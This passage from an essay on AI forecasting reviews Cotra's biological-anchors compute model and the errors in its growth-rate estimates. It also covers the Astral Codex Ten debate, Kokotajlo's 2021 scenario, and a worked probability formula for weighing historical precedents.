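1. Estimate how much computing it would take to train an AI system as capable as a person, using several biological analogues. They included the human brain and all the computing done by animals' brains over the course of evolution.
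2. Take a weighted average of the estimates.
3. Estimate how fast the effective computing available for training will grow, counting both more hardware and more efficient methods.
4. Find the year in which the available computing reaches the amount needed.

The resulting forecast centred on the 2050s. Nobody can check that date yet, but the implied growth rate of effective computing was much too low. Cotra's assumptions implied growth by a factor of about 3.6 a year, whereas the factor in later data was 10.7. A trillionfold increase would take about 22 years at the lower rate and 12 at the higher one.

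Most of the error came from Cotra's estimate of how quickly training methods would become more efficient, which she had also based on an earlier case. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing needed to match a well-known image-recognition program had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. She thought progress on more general AI would be slower, and assumed about 30% a year. The later estimate was 200%, so the image-recognition figure was far too low even before she reduced it. Astral Codex Ten attributes this to the choice of task, because researchers had already found the easy improvements in image recognition but still had much to gain in the most advanced AI. The forecasters who used old electronics products to predict new ones made a similar error.

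Astral Codex Ten concludes that the method was mostly sound and that one bad estimate spoiled the result. With updated growth rates, a later version of the model gives 2030. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disagrees and attributes the problem to the biological analogues. Averaging several estimates cancels their errors only if each has some connection with the truth. In the evolution estimate, more than 90% of the computing came from nematodes, mostly tiny worms that have little to do with how people became intelligent. Astral Codex Ten replies to such criticism that the highest and lowest estimates roughly cancel out, so dropping them barely changes the forecast. But this doesn't show that the remaining analogue, the human brain, is a good guide, and Astral Codex Ten concedes that the average may have come out well by luck.

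In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote a scenario for the years up to 2026 that didn't rely on analogies. Narayanan and Kapoor write that it predicted AI technology with eerie accuracy. Its predictions about AI's effects on society were mostly wrong in direction, which he has conceded. Perhaps detailed reasoning about a technology predicts its capabilities better than its social effects, where precedents might help more. But this is one forecaster, who became well known partly because his technical predictions were right.

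Without a scored test, forecasters can't apply the 46% accuracy from conflicts or the 50% error from electronics to AI's long-run course. They also can't assume that their own judgment is better, because few long-run forecasts of any kind have a record to check. One sensible approach is to estimate separately how likely it is that the precedents apply at all. If w is that probability,

P = w × P₁ + (1 − w) × P₂,

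where P₁ is the chance that AI outperforms people at most work by a given date if it follows the earlier technologies, and P₂ is the chance if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster puts P₁ at 5% and P₂ at 60% for 2035. With w at 80%, the overall forecast is 16%, and with w at 20% it is 49%. Halving P₁ to 2.5% lowers these figures by only two points and half a point. More research on how factories adopted electricity could improve the estimate of P₁, but most of the disagreement is about w.
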